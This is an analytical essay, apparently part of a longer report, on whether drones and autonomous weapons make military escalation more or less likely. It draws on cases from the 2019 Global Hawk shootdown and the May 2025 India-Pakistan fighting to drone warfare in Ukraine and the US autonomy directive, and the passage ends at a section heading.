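### The drone that Iran shot down in 2019

On June 20, 2019, Iran shot down an American RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, near the Strait of Hormuz. The United States said the drone had been in international airspace, and Iran said it had been in Iranian airspace. President Trump approved strikes on Iranian radar and missile sites, then called them off that night. He said he did so ten minutes before they were due, after a general told him that about 150 people would die. He considered that out of proportion to the loss of a drone.

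Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, notes that the aircraft cost $130 million, but that Trump stressed that it had no crew and said a crew "would have made a big, big difference". The United States retaliated with a cyberattack instead. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) concludes that the incident did not lead to a wider war because the aircraft was a drone. That is plausible, though the expected Iranian deaths also mattered, and Trump had publicly suggested that someone on the Iranian side might have fired by mistake.

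American officials had most of a day to consider their response. Software that automatically attacked the source of the missile would have acted within minutes, before anyone had checked where the drone had been flying, and would probably have killed the Iranian missile crew. Iran would then have had to decide how to respond to the deaths of its soldiers, whereas the United States only had to accept the loss of a drone.

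### Experiments on losing a drone

One president's decision is weak evidence of how people generally react, so Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, ran the same invented crisis several times and changed only the aircraft. He recruited 28 people with military experience and randomly assigned them to seven teams, each representing a planning cell at an American air operations centre. Each team had 30 minutes to advise a commander on how to respond after Katunia, a fictional state, shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory.

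Four teams learned that the aircraft was an MQ-1 Predator drone. The other three learned that it was an MC-12 aeroplane whose crew of four had died.

| | Lost a drone (4 teams) | Lost a crewed aircraft (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Planned an operation to recover remains or wreckage | 1, "if easy" | 2 |
| Worried that retaliation would cause unwanted escalation | 4 | 2 |
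| Worried about looking weak | 3 | 2 |
| Expressed a wish to punish Katunia | 0 | 2 |

Although there were few games, the result is unlikely to be due to chance. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes anyway, the chance that they would be exactly the three that had lost a crew is 1 in 35, since there are 35 ways to choose three teams from seven.

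The players' discussions may explain why the teams differed. Players who had lost a drone joked about it, and one asked, "Where do you bury the survivors?" Those who had lost a crew talked about retaliation and about bringing the bodies home. They also wanted to prevent further attacks, and Lin-Greenberg found that such practical concerns took up more of the discussion than anger did.

Unlike the drone, the crewed aircraft had people aboard, and they died. To separate the effects of these two differences, Lin-Greenberg surveyed 158 American officers about a similar scenario. In some versions the pilot died, and in others the pilot was captured or rescued. The officers chose one of five responses, from doing nothing to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

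In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

This is the best evidence for a modern form of Tesla's hope that fighting between machines would not arouse the passions that lead to war. But it concerns a person's reaction to one loss. Katunia's actions were scripted, so it could not respond to the teams, and the game ended after a single decision. One of the teams that had lost a drone threatened to use force if there was another attack and planned to escort the next drone with fighter jets, which would have put pilots within range of the same missiles.

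All the players and officers were American. Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more* (2019) raises the question of whether Chinese or Russian officers would react the same way. The Predator was also an old and fairly cheap aircraft, at about $4 million compared with $17 million for the MC-12. The much more expensive Global Hawk suggests that price is not decisive, but a country might find it harder to accept the loss of an autonomous weapon essential to its defence.

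People can also absorb the loss of a crewed aircraft. In 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officers shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft without permission from Moscow. The pilot died, but President Kennedy did not attack the missile sites. In 1969 North Korea shot down another American aircraft with 31 people aboard. The United States sent a large force to the region but did not attack.

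### The missile that India launched by mistake in 2022

On March 9, 2022, India accidentally launched a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile. It flew for about seven minutes and landed near the town of Mian Channu, more than 100 km inside Pakistan, without killing anyone. Pakistan's air force tracked it and saw it turn towards the border only a few minutes before it landed.

Pakistan could see only one missile, and there was no military crisis at the time. It protested, asked for a joint investigation and did not retaliate. India acknowledged the accident two days after the launch, once Pakistan had made the incident public. India first blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance, and later dismissed three air force officers for not following procedure. Like Payne's models, India had the information that the launch was an accident and did not disclose it immediately.

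A system that fired a missile back whenever one crossed the border would have retaliated against India for a maintenance error. A rule of retaliating only after a second missile would have avoided this, but it would also have let India fire one missile without retaliation, which is the weakness of tit for two tats in Axelrod's tournament.

The same launch would have looked different in May 2025, when India was deliberately firing BrahMos missiles at Pakistan. For *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, McClafferty (2026) interviewed 30 experts, former diplomats and former military personnel from the two countries. Eleven stressed the danger that a technical accident could make a crisis spiral out of control. Their opinions cannot establish how likely that is, but the reasoning is sound. A defender cannot tell from the missile itself whether it was launched by mistake, and although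 a lone missile in peacetime probably was, one that arrives during an exchange of fire is probably an attack.

### Four days in May 2025

In May 2025, India and Pakistan used drones and missiles against each other on a large scale for the first time. The main steps below follow the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), McClafferty's chronology and the National Bureau of Asian Research's *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict*. Times are in Indian Standard Time.

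| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 22 | Gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. |
| May 7, after 1 a.m. | India attacked nine sites that it linked to terrorist groups. Pakistan appears to have shot down several Indian aircraft. |
| Night of May 7–8 | According to India, Pakistan attacked 15 places with drones and missiles. Pakistan denied it. |
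| Morning of May 8 | Indian drones attacked Pakistani air defence radars. |
| Night of May 8–9 | Pakistan attacked 36 places, and India sent drones against four air defence sites. |
| Night of May 9–10 | Pakistan used larger drones and ballistic missiles. India struck at least 11 military sites, including airbases. |
| May 10, 5 p.m. | A ceasefire took effect. |

The two governments had hours between most of these steps, and each usually knew that it was dealing with a real attack. McClafferty concludes that the escalation was mainly deliberate. Brookings' *Lessons for the next India-Pakistan war* (2025) is more sceptical about how well either side controlled it, and describes much of the fighting as improvised and opportunistic, on a battlefield that was at times "frighteningly opaque".

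### Which weapons acted automatically

The clearest candidate is the Israeli Harpy, which hunts radars by itself. India reportedly used it on May 8 together with the Harop, a newer version that also lets an operator choose targets by camera. The Stimson Center found that debris recovered in Pakistan was consistent with both. India has not published how it configured them, so nobody outside its forces can say how many of these attacks were autonomous. Few of the attacks appear to have succeeded. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Drones, Long-Range Anti-radiation Missiles, and the Next Indo-Pakistan Crisis* calls the number of systems disabled almost negligible compared with the number of drones launched.

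Claims about India's defences are harder to interpret. An Indian government release, the Press Information Bureau's *Akashteer*, describes an army control system that combines data from many radars and allows "automated, real-time engagement decisions". It does not explain whether a person had to approve each shot. The release also credits Akashteer with stopping every incoming projectile, although Indian officials admitted on May 10 that drone attacks had caused limited damage at four sites.

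DefStrat, an Indian defence magazine, reports that the air force's command network enabled "automated weapons release permissions". That could mean that software granted permission to fire, or only that it passed on a commander's permission faster. The Press Information Bureau's *Operation SINDOOR* (2025), an official document, mentions that the Akash missile system has an autonomous mode as the alternative to "group mode". "Autonomous" here probably means that a battery works independently of its group's control centre, not that it fires without its crew.

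The public evidence therefore supports the conclusion that detection and tracking were automatic, and that some attacks on radars were probably autonomous. It does not show that software on either side decided to retaliate. India counterattacked on the morning of May 8, hours after the drones it was responding to, and senior officers described the May 10 attacks as the leadership's decision.

### Whether the drones slowed the climb

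Drones gave both governments a way to attack without risking pilots, and no crewed aircraft appears to have crossed into the other side's airspace. Brookings observes that neither military reacted to the nightly drones with extreme alarm, and places them in a "murky middle ground" between missiles and the artillery fire that the two armies often exchange across the line dividing Kashmir. The drones killed few people. Ordinary shelling and shooting near that line killed more than 50, possibly a majority of all the deaths.

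India tried to match its response to the attack, describing its strikes on May 8 as "in the same domain, with the same intensity". But Pakistan had publicly denied attacking, so many Pakistanis saw the strikes as unprovoked. Those who believed India's account might still have found the response excessive, because Pakistan's drones had gone to fairly small cities and India's went to Pakistan's two largest, Karachi and Lahore.

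Lin-Greenberg suggests that a government can more easily keep quiet about losing a drone than about a dead or captured pilot, which helps it avoid retaliating. In 2025 deniability had the opposite effect, because a government that denied sending drones made its rival's reply look like a fresh attack.

Pakistan attacked 15 places on the first night and 36 on the second, a feedback gain of 2.4 by this measure. But India's defences stopped most of the drones, so the damage grew far less than the number of targets. The figure of 15 comes from the Indian government, and some of the drones were cheap decoys meant to confuse radars and use up ammunition.

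Many small attacks could still lead to escalation. Air Marshal Bharti, who directed India's air operations, said that after "relentless attacks" by drones, the leadership decided to strike "where it would hurt". India then went from striking radars to striking airbases, including Nur Khan, which is near Pakistan's army headquarters and the offices that plan for nuclear war. Pakistan's use of ballistic missiles that night may also have contributed to the escalation, and the exact order of events is still disputed.

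The drones had meanwhile been attacking radars that Pakistan needed for its defense. Each successful strike made a larger air attack safer for India, which is bad for crisis stability. Brookings warns that a drone strike on a critical radar could provoke a disproportionate response, because the defender may see it as preparation for a bigger attack.

The drones thus seem to have slowed escalation at first and later helped bring about its final step. The Stimson Center thinks the fighting could have ended on May 7, after India had hit its targets and Pakistan had shot down aircraft. Without drones, Pakistan might have stopped there or gone straight to missiles, and nobody can say which.

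### What automatic replies would have done in 2025

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a fictional scenario in which leaders try to look tough by programming their red lines into fleets of drones. One violation then triggers a response that crosses a more serious red line on the other side, and so on. The chain would stop at any response too small to cross the next line, but the events of May show how hard it would be to program such a response. A program told to answer "with the same intensity" needs a measure of intensity, and India and Pakistan would hardly have agreed on whether a drone over Lahore equalled one over a small town.

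Automatic replies would also have left little time for diplomacy. US Vice President JD Vance called India's prime minister on the evening of May 9 to urge talks with Pakistan, several hours before the strike on Nur Khan. At 9:15 a.m. Indian time on May 10, Pakistan's director-general of military operations tried to call his Indian counterpart, who was reportedly in a meeting. The two first spoke at 1:15 p.m. and agreed on the ceasefire at 3:30 p.m.

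Six and a quarter hours passed between the first call and the agreement. If both sides had automatically answered each missile as it landed, and each missile took seven minutes to arrive, a round of one missile in each direction would have lasted 14 minutes. The two sides could have completed 26 rounds in that time, unless somebody switched off the systems or the missiles ran out.

### Whether cheaper losses invite more incidents

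The main objection to Lin-Greenberg's hopeful result is that governments may use drones more often, and shoot at them more readily, because nobody is aboard. Lin-Greenberg accepts much of this. In another of his wargames, players were more willing to shoot down a rival's aircraft if it was a drone. In a later book, quoted by Space Daily, he writes that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder". These intermediate steps give leaders more places to stop, but they also make each step up easier.

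The total danger is the number of incidents multiplied by the chance that each one escalates. Suppose crewed flights lead to two shoot-downs in ten years, each with a 30 per cent chance of military retaliation. That is an average of 0.6 retaliations. If drones lead to 20 shoot-downs in the same period, they are safer only if the chance of retaliation for each is below 3 per cent.

The Global Hawk case supports both sides of the argument. An Iranian commander said afterwards that a crewed American aircraft had been flying nearby and that Iran had chosen not to shoot at it. If only crewed aircraft had been in the area, Iran might not have shot one down. But when it shot down the drone, the United States responded with a cyberattack rather than an airstrike. The false alarm of 1983 and the stray missile of 2022 cannot test the objection, because in neither case did one side destroy the other's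 uncrewed machine.

The 2025 conflict supports the objection more strongly. *Newspaper Clippings* (2025), a press digest from DRDO, India's defence research agency, carried Indian media reports that air defence units had stopped more than 600 Pakistani drones. Pakistan claimed to have shot down 48 Indian drones between the evening of May 8 and midday on May 9. Even if both figures are inflated, the two countries lost far more drones in four days than the number of crewed aircraft they would have risked.

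Those losses do not seem to have caused the escalation. India said it struck the airbases because Pakistani drones kept attacking, not because it had lost its own. Lin-Greenberg's experiments measure how people respond when a rival destroys their drone, and they give no reason to expect the same patience from people under attack by a rival's drones. Basrur, an Indian analyst, regards drones as a relatively restrained form of escalation but fears that they will make small cross-border attacks normal, and that one could grow into a larger conflict.

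### Crises that ended badly

A list of crises that people managed to contain is a biased sample. If the alarm of 1983 had led to a nuclear war, few people would be left to study it. The first three events here are also a very small sample. Even if each had a 63 per cent chance of ending badly, all three would end peacefully about one time in 20 (0.37³ ≈ 0.05).

Horowitz and colleagues write that accidents have increased tensions between countries many times without leading to escalation, and that there are no known cases of accidental war. This record is reassuring, but people decided how to respond to nearly all of those accidents, so it provides little evidence about systems that would respond by themselves.

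The United States and Iran also show how quickly restraint can fail once people die. Six months after the Global Hawk incident, a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor. The United States bombed the militia it held responsible. After a crowd attacked the American embassy in Baghdad, the United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. Iran fired ballistic missiles at American bases in Iraq on January 8, 2020. Hours later, an Iranian air defence crew expecting a counterattack shot down a Ukrainian airliner and killed all 176 people aboard. An Iranian commander said the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile, could not reach his superiors and had ten seconds to decide.

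Petrov's service had made a similar mistake less than four weeks before his false alarm. On September 1, 1983, a Soviet air defence fighter shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed off course, killing 269 people. The fighter pilot and his commanders had tracked the airliner for much longer than ten seconds and still took it for a military intruder. The United States condemned the attack and imposed sanctions but did not respond with force.

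## Drones against drones in Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine send drones against each other every night. Russia attacks Ukrainian cities with a mix of cheap decoys and Shaheds, long-range Iranian-designed drones that it now builds itself and calls Gerans. Ukraine defends itself partly with interceptor drones, small, fast aircraft that chase attacking drones and destroy them in the air. Interceptors destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones in May 2026, according to the Ukrainian general Oleksandr Syrskyi, cited in UNN's *Next-generation interceptors*.

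This is probably the closest anyone has come to Tesla's fighting machines, but people are not just spectators, because the attacking drones are aimed at power stations and towns and the interceptors do not stop all of them. In the same month at least 274 civilians died and 1,763 were injured, the highest monthly casualty total in four years, according to United Nations figures quoted by the German foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung.

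### What the software does and what people still do

In June 2026 Ukraine's Ministry of Defense announced in *Next-generation interceptors* that a new interceptor had passed a combat test in the Kharkiv region and that it automated 95 per cent of an interception. An operator watches the targets on a screen, selects one and gives the order to engage. The software then flies the interceptor to the target, recognises the target and homes in on it.

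The figure of 95 per cent is a little misleading, because the remaining 5 per cent includes both choosing the target and deciding to strike. Under the American definition the interceptor is semi-autonomous, although headlines called it autonomous. Even this much automation was not yet widespread. In August, РБК-Україна's *Штучний інтелект допомагає знищувати "Шахеди"* (2026) reported that only some drone systems had software to help the operator lock on to a target and hold it.

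The table compares this interceptor with an ordinary attack drone that has machine vision, and with the two attacks in which software reportedly chose the target.

| Step | New interceptor | Attack drone with machine vision | Bakhmut test, 2024 | Zaporizhzhia strike, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Sensors and operator | Pilot, by camera | Software | Software, near a site that people chose |
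| Choosing one | Operator | Pilot | Software | Software |
| Flying there | Software | Pilot | Software | Software |
| Final approach | Software | Software | Software | Software |
| Last human decision | Order to engage one target | Marking one target | Launch into an area | Launch towards a site |

Ground robots have also fought, mostly by remote control. In December 2024 Ukraine's Khartiia brigade reported attacking near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with ground robots and drones but no infantry. Soldiers steered the machines from a distance, which kept people out of danger, and software made none of the decisions.

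### Why jamming favours autonomy

A pilot who flies a drone by radio needs one link for the video and another for the commands. A jammer drowns these signals in noise. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, so if the jammer and the pilot's transmitter are equally powerful, then at the drone

jamming ÷ signal = (distance to pilot ÷ distance to jammer)²

Suppose a jammer stands beside the target, 10 km from the pilot, and its signal is as strong as the pilot's at the halfway point. When the drone has 1 km left to fly, the jamming is 81 times as strong as the pilot's signal. Better antennas and frequency changes help, but the link is still most likely to fail just before the drone arrives.

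The simplest remedy for jamming is software that completes the attack after the pilot has marked a target. The defender can then jam from farther away, so the pilot loses the video feed before finding anything to mark. The attacker's next remedy is software that finds a target by itself. This removes the person from the choice of target, though to an engineer it may look like a modest extension of the same program. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) adds that under heavy jamming nobody can check afterwards what the drone saw or attacked.

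Both armies also counter jamming without autonomy, by flying drones that trail a long optical fibre. A jammer cannot affect the fibre, so the pilot keeps control to the end. But the fibre adds weight, can snag and limits range, which makes it impractical for an interceptor chasing a fast target over long distances. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* reports that Russian manufacturers have begun fitting attack drones with jammers to defeat interceptors.

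Since the summer of 2026 Russia has used jet-powered Shaheds, which fly at 500 to 600 km an hour, according to Euromaidan Press. The older propeller-driven ones fly at about 185. *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* (Katola, 2026) reports that the faster drones can cut the reaction time of Ukraine's mobile gun crews from about a minute to six seconds. Tripling a drone's speed can cut reaction time about tenfold because the crew still needs as long to aim and fire. For example, a drone that a crew first sees 4.2 km away arrives in 81 seconds at 185 km an hour and in 27 seconds at 555. If aiming and firing take 21 seconds, the crew has 60 seconds left in the first case and 6 in the second.

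A mistaken interception usually wastes one cheap drone, so automating this defence looks fairly safe, except that Ukrainian pilots hunt the jet drones in the same sky. Mykhailo Drapatyi, the Ukrainian commander-in-chief, said that F-16 fighters shoot down 40 per cent of the jet drones destroyed (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). An interceptor that chose its own targets would have to distinguish an F-16 from a jet drone, as Patriot batteries had to distinguish a Tornado from a missile in 2003.

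### Ten drones near Bakhmut

The only source for the claim that autonomous drones killed soldiers near Bakhmut is Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who heads a Ukrainian drone company. In June 2026 he told *New Scientist* about a 2024 test in which ten quadcopters flew to the front line and then switched to what he called "Terminator Mode", in which the software was meant to find and attack anything in a set area. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as saying that there was no connection to the drones, not even video. He said his company had not repeated the test.

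So nobody watched the attack. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) reports that piloted drones sent to inspect the area afterwards found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, and that the company concluded its quadcopters had killed them. The inference is reasonable, but on an active front something else could have killed the men. Kokhanovskyy also sells drones, so he has a commercial interest in the claim. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports the deaths with the caution "if true", whereas Castellanos-Jankiewicz treats them as fact.

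If the account is right, this was an autonomous attack by any usual definition, though it may not have been the first. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that Kargu-2 drones, which could attack without a data link, had hunted retreating fighters in Libya in 2020. The panel did not say that the drones had killed anyone.

The test provides little evidence of how well the software could tell people apart. An instruction to attack everything in an area assumes that nobody there should be spared, so the software does not need to make that distinction. A wounded soldier, a man trying to surrender or a lost Ukrainian patrol would all have counted as targets.

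### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The strike of July 6, 2026 left more physical evidence. A Molniya, a small Russian fixed-wing drone, exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) details the findings of an investigation by *The New York Times*. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators found cameras and a small Nvidia computer, a Jetson Orin, which costs a few hundred dollars, but no antennas for a pilot to control the drone. The computer's memory was not encrypted, and Ukrainian experts said it held images of the terrain for navigation and code listing the kinds of object the drone was trained to attack.

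The radio silence and missing antennas would not be enough to rule out a pilot, because a drone controlled through an optical fibre also emits no radio signal. Together with the code, they are good evidence that no pilot was flying. But nearly all of this evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and specialists, who have an interest in publicising Russian attacks on civilians. The reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and the article did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. Nvidia confirmed only that the photographs showed its product, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

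The software also played a smaller part in the deaths than many headlines suggest. People sent the drone to the petrol station, and the software was apparently meant to pick out an object such as a propane tank as the drone approached. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that the drone failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The software had selected a tank, or would have, but the people died because the drone flew badly.

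The drone may not even have been autonomous in the American sense, since the tanks at one petrol station could count as a specific group of targets that its operators had selected. That depends on whether the Russian crew knew the tanks were there, and on whether the software would have attacked a similar tank that it happened to pass on the way. Reading the code could answer only the second question.

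The strike was still serious, because a drone that worked perfectly would have blown up fuel tanks in a city. Meduza reports that Ukraine says Russia has tested such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, and that Ukraine is testing software that selects its own targets in Russian-annexed Crimea. No deaths from the Ukrainian tests were known by late August.

### From interceptors to jet drones and back

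*A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) describes one cycle of measure and countermeasure in 2026. Russia began the year by expanding its drone factories. Ukraine mass-produced interceptors that it had proved in combat in 2025, and in March they flew nearly 55 per cent more sorties than in February. Russia launched 2,500 drones in one week of May, but the interceptors destroyed so many that Russian attacks then declined noticeably.

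Russia responded with jet-powered drones, launching about 350 in June and 1,500 in July. Harasym and colleagues blame Ukraine's leaders for failing to anticipate this. Two developers had presented interceptors for use against jet drones by early June, according to РБК-Україна's *Українські дрони почали самостійно збивати "Шахеди" (відео перехоплення)* (2026), so Ukraine was not held back by lack of an idea for a faster interceptor. But on September 22 Katola was still describing a new interceptor as moving towards mass production. NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026) reports that by October Ukraine had also placed more than a dozen AI-guided gun turrets near Kyiv.

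Ukrainian official figures show the share of jet drones stopped rising quickly:

| Period in 2026 | Jet drones launched | Share stopped | Not stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | 2,730 | 55% | about 1,230 |
| October | about 3,900 | 66% | about 1,330 |
| November 22–28 | about 1,130 in the week | 77% | 255, or about 1,100 a month |

The number of jet Shaheds launched in October is calculated from other figures. Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* gives 6,473 Shaheds of all types launched and 4,859 destroyed, with success rates of 66 per cent against jets and 89 per cent against the rest. Together, these numbers imply that about 3,900 were jets. The September figures are from President Zelensky, and the November figures are from Vivdych (2026), *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*.

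Ukraine's success rate rose by 22 percentage points in about two months, but roughly as many jet drones got through (last column) because Russia launched so many more. On December 6 Drapatyi put the rate at 80 per cent and called the remaining 20 per cent "a bloody awful situation".

These figures warrant some caution. Ukraine has reasons to publish high rates, which reassure the public and show allies that their weapons are well used. It also has reasons to stress what it lacks, and Drapatyi mentioned a shortage of air-to-air missiles in the same press conference. Commanders can also choose which day to report. NV's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026) describes the air force's result on September 30, but the average for that month was 55 per cent. Ukraine also offers units fivefold reward points for downing a jet drone, which gives them a reason to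 claim doubtful cases. Russia's defence ministry regularly announces how many Ukrainian drones it has shot down, but seldom how many got through, so nobody can calculate a comparable rate for Russia.

Cost matters as much as the success rate, since a defence that works can still be too expensive to continue. РБК-Україна, drawing on Reuters, describes interceptor drones as several times cheaper to use than anti-aircraft missiles. The average cost of destroying a drone is the price of each interceptor or missile divided by its chance of a hit. With illustrative prices, a $3,000 interceptor that hits one time in three costs $9,000 per drone destroyed, while a $1 million missile that hits nine times in ten costs about $1.1 million. This difference shows why Ukraine can accept interceptors that usually miss, and why drones that only fighters and missiles can catch are valuable to Russia even when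 most are shot down.

Ukraine reached something like a settled balance against the old propeller-driven drones, and Drapatyi says it now stops 95 to 100 per cent of them, depending on the weather. That success made a new drone worth building. The two sides have been equally capable only briefly, as the advantage passed from one to the other, and each stage has lasted a few months. This fits Tesla's argument that every weapon prompts efforts to defeat it. It also supports Leys's doubt that rivals can learn to predict each other's machines, because what Ukraine learned about interception in May was of limited use in August.

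The feedback in this arms race depends on decisions and work in ministries and factories. When Russia saw that its drones were failing, it developed another model and increased production, which took months and involved thousands of people. The arms race is clearly unstable, but it is nothing like a flash war, because an interceptor that hits its target does not trigger an attack by a second drone within seconds.

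### A war with few lines left to cross

The absence of a flash war in Ukraine is weak evidence that autonomous weapons are safe. Russia and Ukraine have been striking each other for years, so neither faces a decision about whether to strike first, and an accident can't start a war between them. When a drone's faulty flight killed three people in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine was already attacking targets inside Russia, so it had no peacetime restraint to abandon in response.

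Few encounters in the fighting are also dangerous in this way, because in most of them a person chooses the target on at least one side, and an interceptor attacks the incoming drone, not the crew that launched it. There is no public record of two autonomous weapons exchanging fire. If they did, the soldiers nearby would already expect to be attacked at any moment, whereas patrols that meet in peacetime must decide whether a shot means war.

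### The drones that crossed into Poland

NATO's borders remain important lines because its members have promised to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. On the night of September 9–10, 2025, during a large attack on Ukraine, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland. Polish and Dutch fighters shot down three or four of them, the first time NATO aircraft had fired on Russian drones over allied territory. Many of the drones were Gerberas, light decoys that often carry no explosive. Nobody was hurt, and the worst damage, to a house in the village of Wyryki, reportedly came from a missile that a Polish F-16 had fired at a drone.

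Governments disagreed about whether Russia had sent the drones into Poland on purpose. Russia said it had not planned to hit anything in Poland. Belarus said that jamming had thrown the drones off course, and it had warned Poland that they were coming. President Trump said the incursion could have been a mistake. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, rejected this and pointed out that many of the drones had flown in directly from Belarus for the first time.

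The number of drones that cross a border is weaker evidence of intent than it seems, because jamming or falsifying satellite signals can divert all the drones that rely on them at once. In August 2025 a drone crashed in southern Estonia, and the authorities there thought it was a Ukrainian drone bound for Russia that Russian jamming had diverted. Such interference encourages both armies to use autonomous drones, and it also makes it harder for neighbouring countries to tell an accident from a deliberate test.

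Poland could respond without settling the question. It shot at the drones over its own territory, called for formal consultations with its allies and did not strike back at Russia or Belarus. Two days later NATO announced Eastern Sentry, an operation to strengthen its air defences from the Arctic to the Black Sea. The response was larger than the damage, but it was defensive, and Russia did not attack in response.

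Other governments were equally restrained. On September 13 a Russian drone spent about 50 minutes in Romanian airspace. Two F-16s followed it with permission to fire, but the pilots held back because of the risk to people below. Later that month drone sightings closed Copenhagen airport for several hours. Danish authorities could not say who had flown the drones, so they had nobody to retaliate against.

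These cases are encouraging about how people handle ambiguous intrusions by uncrewed machines. They fit Lin-Greenberg's experiments on lost drones only loosely, because here governments were deciding how to treat a rival's drones over their own territory. The cases also involved hardly any deaths. A drone with a full warhead hitting a block of flats in Poland would have been a much harder test, and whether a stray drone hits a field or a building is largely luck.

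Restraint also carries a risk. If some of the flights were deliberate, Russia could learn from them which radars switched on, how quickly fighters arrived and what NATO would tolerate, much as the program Tester probed its opponents in Axelrod's second tournament. If NATO shot down every intruder, Russia would lose a drone with each probe, but Russia itself would not be hit. Software could apply that rule, but near the border it would need precise limits on where it could pursue a drone. The drone over Romania eventually flew back towards Ukraine. If an autonomous interceptor had followed it there without orders, a NATO weapon would have entered the war because its software lacked such a limit.

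## Rules meant to stop automated clashes from spreading

A government can decide on its own where its interceptors may fly. It can also agree with a rival on how their machines should behave when they meet, limit how much its weapons may fire without human approval, or sign a treaty. These rules address different failures, and some are much easier for a rival to check than others.

### The Pentagon's rules for its own weapons

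Directive 3000.09, the American policy on autonomy in weapons, mainly aims to prevent the first mistaken shot. The Department of Defense wants to be sufficiently confident that a weapon will complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. A weapon that can't do so must break off or ask an operator before continuing. A patrol drone chasing an intruder would therefore have to turn back or check with its operator at the edge of its area. Senior officials may also have to review an approved autonomous weapon again if engineers substantially change its algorithms, or if commanders want to use it in new surroundings or against new targets.

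The 2012 version limited only time, and the 2023 revision added the limit on area. In his notes on the new text, Paul Scharre also points out a softer standard (CNAS, 2023). The Pentagon's measures once had to "ensure" that a weapon would behave as intended, and now they have to "provide sufficient confidence" that it will.

A limit on area works because a weapon that searches more ground meets more things it could mistake for a target. Roughly,

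chance of an unintended attack ≈ lookalikes per square km × area searched × chance of mistaking each one

CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) describes LOCAAS, an American weapon designed to search about 160 square km for missile launchers. If there is one similar-looking lorry per 1,000 square km and the weapon mistakes one in 20 for a launcher, the chance of a wrong attack is 0.8 per cent, rising to about 8 per cent over ten times the area. LOCAAS passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because officials feared unintended engagements, especially over larger areas or longer searches. A data link to an operator could have reduced the risk, but it would have added cost and an enemy could have jammed it.

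If the target can move, the area it could be in also grows with time. An earlier American anti-ship missile, the TASM, searched wherever its target could have gone since launch. A ship travelling at 30 knots could be anywhere within about 2,400 square km after half an hour, and within four times that area after an hour.

The directive exempts weapons from the senior review if an operator supervises them and they defend uncrewed craft, although they still need testing. Senior officials may therefore never have considered what happens if two patrol drones fire at each other in self-defence. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* adds that people read the directive as covering the drone or missile, but not the command software that may soon choose targets for hundreds of them.

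A country can adopt these rules without its rivals' agreement, but its rivals cannot check whether it will follow them. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon would not discuss the review of any particular weapon. A rival could repeatedly watch an American drone turn back at an unmarked boundary without learning whether it would do so in a crisis.

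### Where the directive stands in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days from June 5, or until September 3, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text by early December, so the 2023 version is probably still in force.

It is unclear whether the directive's best-known requirement, for appropriate levels of human judgement, still applies. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reported in March that a January Pentagon memo had "apparently removed" it, but Arms Control Today still described it as part of the directive in its July/August issue. The memo may have left the requirement out without changing the directive itself.

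Congress may put some of these rules into law. A draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on June 10 would require a way to stop each weapon, a fail-safe for returning it to manual control, and records of how it selected its targets. It would also create a central record of failures and near misses. Near misses are presumably much more common than accidents, so this record could reveal a growing danger earlier than a record of accidents alone. But the bill relies on a Pentagon office for testing, and the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

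Gallego (2026), a US senator, objected to the 90-day deadline in a letter. He worried, among other things, that an adversary might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon to cause an accident, because the United States could then lose access to foreign bases. Tests for ordinary malfunctions might not reveal that weakness.

### The Incidents at Sea model

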